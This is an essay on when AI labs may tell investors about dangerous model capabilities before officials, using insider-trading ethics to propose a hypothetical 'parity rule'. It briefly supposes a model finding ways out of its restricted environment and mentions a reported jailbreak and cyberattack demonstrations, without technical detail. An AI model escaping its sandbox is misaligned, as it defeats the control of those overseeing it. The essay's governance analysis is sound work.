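People live with many risks they never individually agreed to, such as traffic, but they accept the risks of traffic under published rules that they can vote to change. They have no such say over an AI model they have never heard of, even if many of them benefit from AI.

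Publishing a warning can increase the danger by informing attackers. If a hospital's computers have a security flaw, patients can't fix it themselves, so they might prefer that the hospital finish its repairs before anyone publishes the flaw. People's claim to be told about a danger is compatible with a delay that protects them, but not with one that only protects a product launch or a share price.

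Legislators, courts and inspectors can sometimes hold companies to account without publicity. However, somebody has to tell them there is something to investigate, and an agency that tested a model and missed the danger has its own reason to keep quiet. After the repair, publishing a record of who was told what, and when, would expose such failures without helping attackers while the repair was under way. The need for accountability therefore supports a time limit on secrecy more strongly than it supports immediate publication.

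### Whether it is wrong to profit from a head start

None of these arguments justifies telling investors before officials. Some writers nonetheless see little wrong with letting people profit from what they hear early. The most influential is the law professor Henry Manne, who defended insider trading in his 1966 book *Insider Trading and the Stock Market*. He dismissed moral objections as variations on "it's just not right", a phrase that *The Final Step to Insider Trading Reform* (Anderson, 2016) traces to a law student's comment in class.

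Manne (1985) restated his case for allowing insider trading in *Insider Trading and Property Rights in New Information*. He argued that someone who sells shares just before good news would have sold them anyway, so an insider who buys them does the seller no harm. Insiders' trades also push the price towards the level it would reach if everyone knew the facts, and being allowed to trade rewards the employees who create valuable news. Very few companies banned the practice while they were free to choose, which suggested to Manne that a ban does not help shareholders.

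Economists have since qualified some of these claims. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg (2021), in *Informed Trading and Its Regulation*, agree that trading on better information makes prices more accurate, but find that it also makes markets less liquid, because dealers who keep losing to better-informed traders charge everyone more to trade. Fishman and Hagerty describe a model in which shareholders permit insider trading even though a ban would be better for society, so the lack of company bans is weaker evidence than Manne thought.

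His claim about prices also depends on insiders understanding the news. Werhane (1989), in *The ethics of insider trading*, pointed out that insiders seldom have all the facts and may push a price too far. Someone with early knowledge of Mythos, for example, could have moved cybersecurity share prices in the wrong direction.

Werhane also objected on moral grounds, drawing on Adam Smith's account of competition. On this view, markets work well when traders restrain their self-interest and meet on roughly equal terms, and insider trading destroys that equality. But people often trade fairly without knowing the same things. Moore, in *What is Really Unethical About Insider Trading?*, imagines a traveller who pays a Vermont farmer $75 for an antique chest that would sell for $2,500 in the city. She suspects that most people would not think the traveller had to tell the farmer what the chest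 was worth.

In 1979 the legal scholar Victor Brudney proposed a narrower test that avoids this problem. The test is whether other people could lawfully overcome the advantage. The farmer could have asked an antiques dealer, but an ordinary investor cannot get a company's secrets by working harder. *Rule 10b-5 Duty to Disclose* quotes Brudney's definition of nonpublic information as "information that investors may not lawfully acquire without the consent of the source".

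Moore objects that access is a matter of degree. She argues that she could have learned a plumber's skills by becoming a plumber, just as an outsider could have become a corporate insider. The objection is weak for capability briefings, because an ordinary investor can't choose to become one of the funds a lab invites. Glater (2018), in *Insiders, Outsiders, & Fair Access*, finds an idea similar to Brudney's in the *Chiarella* dissent, and argues that courts should ask whether everyone could have obtained the information lawfully. He would also require insiders to announce their trades in advance, so that high-speed traders could move the price before the insiders profited.

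Alan Strudler and Eric Orts called insider trading law a "theoretical mess" in 1999, as Douglas (2023) notes. Strudler (2009), in *The Moral Problem in Insider Trading*, rejects the arguments from harm and unfairness in their usual forms and locates the wrong in deception. His argument has four steps:

1. A company's secrets belong to the company, and through it to the shareholders.
2. The company cannot legitimately give its managers the right to trade on them. Managers with that right could spread rumours or sabotage a product to profit from the change in price, and shareholders would rarely find out in time. A contract that left shareholders so exposed would be unconscionable, meaning grossly unfair to one side.
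3. An insider who trades is therefore always using information that they have no right to use.
4. Such a person must disclose the information before trading, and one who stays silent deceives the other side.

Strudler's argument is hard to apply to shadow trading with a lab's permission. Suppose a lab tells a fund about an unreleased model and lets the fund bet against a security company. The lab has agreed to the trade, and its own shareholders may lose nothing. The bet still fails Brudney's test, because no other investor in the security company could have learned about the model without the lab's consent. Anderson defends insider trading that a company has licensed, but that defence doesn't clearly extend to this bet, because the lab can't give permission on behalf of the security company's shareholders.

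### Cheating traders and failing to warn people

In discussing insider trading, Strudler imagines a brilliant engineer, Edna, who studies engines for years and discovers that most of the world's Toyotas will soon break down because their engines will melt. She tells nobody and bets against Toyota's shares. Strudler thinks she does nothing wrong, because a trader can know far more than the other side without treating it unfairly.

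That may be a fair judgment about her dealings with other traders, but Strudler doesn't discuss the drivers. Someone whose engine melts on a motorway could complain that Edna knew about the danger and kept quiet. The complaint would be just as strong if she had never traded shares. She could avoid it by warning Toyota and the public.

Telling some people about a dangerous capability first can give investors an unfair advantage or leave the public unprotected, and either can happen without the other. Suppose a lab shows a fund that its model can shut down power stations, forbids the fund to trade on the news, and tells no official. No trader has lost anything unfairly, but the power stations are in danger and unprotected. In another case, the lab tells a security agency first, waits until operators have repaired every station's systems, and then lets the fund trade before the public hears.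 The stations are safe, but the fund has an advantage that other investors could not lawfully overcome.

Insider trading law deals mainly with unfairness to traders and to the owners of information. In *Dirks*, for example, the Supreme Court asked whether an insider had betrayed shareholders for personal gain. A briefing can therefore be legal even if the lab hasn't done enough for the people in danger. A lab that has warned the government still has to stop its investors from misusing what they know.

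### A parity rule for capability briefings

A safety rule modelled on Regulation FD could require a lab to give a designated evaluator the same information before it briefs any investor on a dangerous capability. The version in the table is hypothetical, although most of its parts have precedents.

| Part of the rule | What it would require |
|---|---|
| Trigger | A demonstration, document or conversation that gives a current or prospective investor unpublished information about a dangerous capability |
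| Recipient | A designated evaluator, such as CAISI for American labs, which gets everything the investor will get and the test results behind it |
| Clock | Notice before the briefing, or within 24 hours of discovering an accidental one |
| Trading ban | The investor may not trade the lab's shares or any other affected security, or bet on a release date, until the information is public or out of date. It may still buy new shares from the lab |
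| Public notice | Within 90 days, the lab publishes the date of the briefing, the number of investors and the general kind of capability. The evaluator may postpone this for stated safety reasons, and the lab must later disclose the postponement |

Unlike Regulation FD, the rule doesn't require immediate publication, which would inform attackers. It also has no exception for investors who promise secrecy, because their promise doesn't protect the people in danger.

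The trigger for disclosure needs a definition of a dangerous capability. Labs could use their own published thresholds, but they should give notice before a model reaches them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) similarly recommends that a government-run AI project require staff to report capabilities well below the level at which it would have to pause.

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, offers another precedent by proposing that developers confidentially tell the federal government every quarter how far they have automated AI research, and report material changes within four business days. These filings would not depend on what a lab tells its investors. Four business days would be too slow for a parity rule, because a fund could trade for most of a week before the evaluator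 heard anything.

Even if investors and evaluators received the same information at the same time, investors could act on it sooner. A fund manager who hears one alarming sentence can sell shares within a minute, while an evaluator may need days of testing to judge the danger. A trading ban is therefore at least as important as the order in which people are told.

A lab could comply with the rule by telling nobody, because the rule governs the order of disclosure but doesn't require it. The rule would therefore work properly only alongside a law that made labs report dangerous capabilities. The rule might also discourage labs from discussing safety with investors who could have restrained them. *Returning to Common-Law Principles of Insider Trading After United States v. Newman* (2016) makes a related criticism of Regulation FD, that it may slow the production of useful information.

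The evaluator could also receive a notice and do nothing with it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for mandatory testing by CAISI before release, under which a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. It concludes that such a requirement would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with the testing. Reading a notice takes less work than testing a model, but an understaffed office might still overlook an important one.

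A lab could even use the trading ban to keep a shareholder from selling. Verstein's *Insider Tainting* describes tips that companies give to stop the recipient from trading. Mamma.com's managers, for example, made it legally risky for Mark Cuban to sell his shares by telling him about the company's planned share sale. A lab that feared a large shareholder was about to sell could invite it to a demonstration of a dangerous capability. The rule should therefore require the lab to get the shareholder's consent to the ban before revealing anything, as the European procedure for market soundings does.

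### A private fundraising demonstration

Suppose an unlisted lab wants to raise $10 billion and plans to show six funds an unreleased model breaking into a copy of a bank's payment system. Regulation FD does not apply, and the funds might keep the secret for months. Under the parity rule, the lab would have to give CAISI the same demonstration and the test results first. That might take a day of staff time, and CAISI would have no power to stop the fundraising. The funds could buy the lab's new shares but could not bet against the bank.

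The rule works best in this case, because no current law would make the lab tell officials so early. But a lab could get around it by leaving out the break-in and describing the model vaguely, as "a generation ahead at coding". Experienced investors would guess what it had left out. Anthropic's 2023 slides about its planned Claude-Next model would not have triggered the rule either, because they contained a forecast and no test result.

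A trigger that covered every unpublished claim about an unreleased model would close this gap, but it would also overwhelm CAISI with marketing material. Letting CAISI request any investor presentation afterwards, as SEC staff can under Rule 163B, would be more practical. Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* would go further and require companies that raise the public's savings on a large scale to meet public disclosure standards. This would inform small investors about more of the risks, but it would also inform attackers.

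### An investor that also hosts and tests the model

A cloud provider might own 10% of a lab, store its weights and test its models. If a model starts finding ways out of its restricted environment, the provider's engineers may need to know within minutes, and making them wait until the lab had briefed an official would be dangerous. The lab should be able to alert the engineers and the evaluator at the same time with one message. The evaluator would lose its head start, which has little value here, and the engineers could begin work immediately.

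A rule is harder to write for discoveries that investors make themselves. When Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak in Fable 5, they told Anthropic. No lab had briefed an investor, so the parity rule in the table would not have applied, even though Amazon, a shareholder, knew about the weakness before the government did. To cover such cases, the rule would have to require strategic investors to notify the evaluator when they notify the lab. CAISI could then have examined the jailbreak before Amazon's chief executive described it to the Treasury secretary. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers later thought highly of the model's original safeguards, so their advice might have led to a calmer response.

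The trading ban would also be difficult to enforce. Banks use information barriers, internal rules that keep confidential information away from their traders, and a cloud provider could do the same for the staff who manage its investments. But these rules can't easily cover a chief executive, who oversees both the investments and the staff with confidential information. Andy Jassy knew about the jailbreak and ran Amazon, which owned the stake in Anthropic. A rule that let strategic investors sell a lab's shares only on dates fixed long in advance would be easier to enforce, because it wouldn't depend on who knew what.

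### A listed lab with a market-moving security finding

Suppose a large listed lab finds that its model can defeat the main product of a small listed security company. If the finding is too minor to affect the lab's value, Regulation FD would not stop an executive from mentioning it to a hedge fund. The parity rule would still apply, because the danger triggers it regardless of the effect on the lab's shares. The evaluator would hear first and could alert the security company, and the fund would not be allowed to bet against that company.

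This protection means that people who buy the security company's shares before the finding becomes public will probably pay too much. Trading by the fund would have corrected the price sooner, and Fox and colleagues would count more accurate prices as a real benefit. But a sudden, unexplained fall in the shares could also lead attackers to the vulnerable product. The delay seems worth the cost to buyers if the repair takes two weeks, but if it takes a year, many more people will buy at the wrong price, and the case for a public warning becomes much stronger.

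No trading ban can stop every kind of profit because, as Manne pointed out, people with inside information can also benefit by not trading. A fund that had planned to buy the security company's shares can cancel the purchase, and nobody can prove why.

The rule also needs to cover public announcements. If the lab published its finding without briefing any investor first, investors and attackers would learn of it at the same time, and the security company would have no time to write a patch. Counting publication as a briefing would give the evaluator, and through it the company, advance notice. The evaluator's staff would then know a secret that could move share prices, so the trading ban would have to cover them too.

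### A government likely to exploit what it learns

The parity rule assumes that the evaluator wants to prevent harm. Suppose a lab's model finds a way into the telephone networks of 40 countries, and the lab's own government wants to use it for spying. If the lab told the government before any investor, it would be following the rule, but people in those countries might be worse off than if the lab had told nobody. The rule fails here because it controls who hears first, not what they do with the information. Choosing CAISI, a civilian body, as the recipient would not remove the problem, because experts from other agencies may take part in its tests.

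An independent recipient would help if it had a duty to get flaws repaired and no role in intelligence work. It could be a private evaluator, an international body or a public agency with legal protection from the security services. But a private evaluator might depend on labs for its income and would have no power to order repairs. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that private assessors would have to build their organisations from scratch. It suggests that a government body could be faster and perhaps more independent, given that there are only about five frontier labs to assess. A government body may be less subject to the labs' influence than a private evaluator, but more subject to that of intelligence agencies.

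Sending the same notice to several recipients at once might work better than relying on any one of them. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests adapting CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to send urgent warnings to top officials, including the president. In its first year, the system cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour. By 1979, an automated version delivered each message to all its recipients simultaneously.

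A lab that learned of a flaw in the telephone networks could notify CAISI, an independent evaluator and the equipment makers in one message. A spy agency could still learn of the flaw, but it would know that the makers were already working on a patch, so the flaw would be much less useful to it. Each extra recipient would make a leak more likely, and the government might forbid the lab to send the message abroad. The lab should also avoid copying a weakness of CRITIC, which let any official write a warning but only the NSA send it on.
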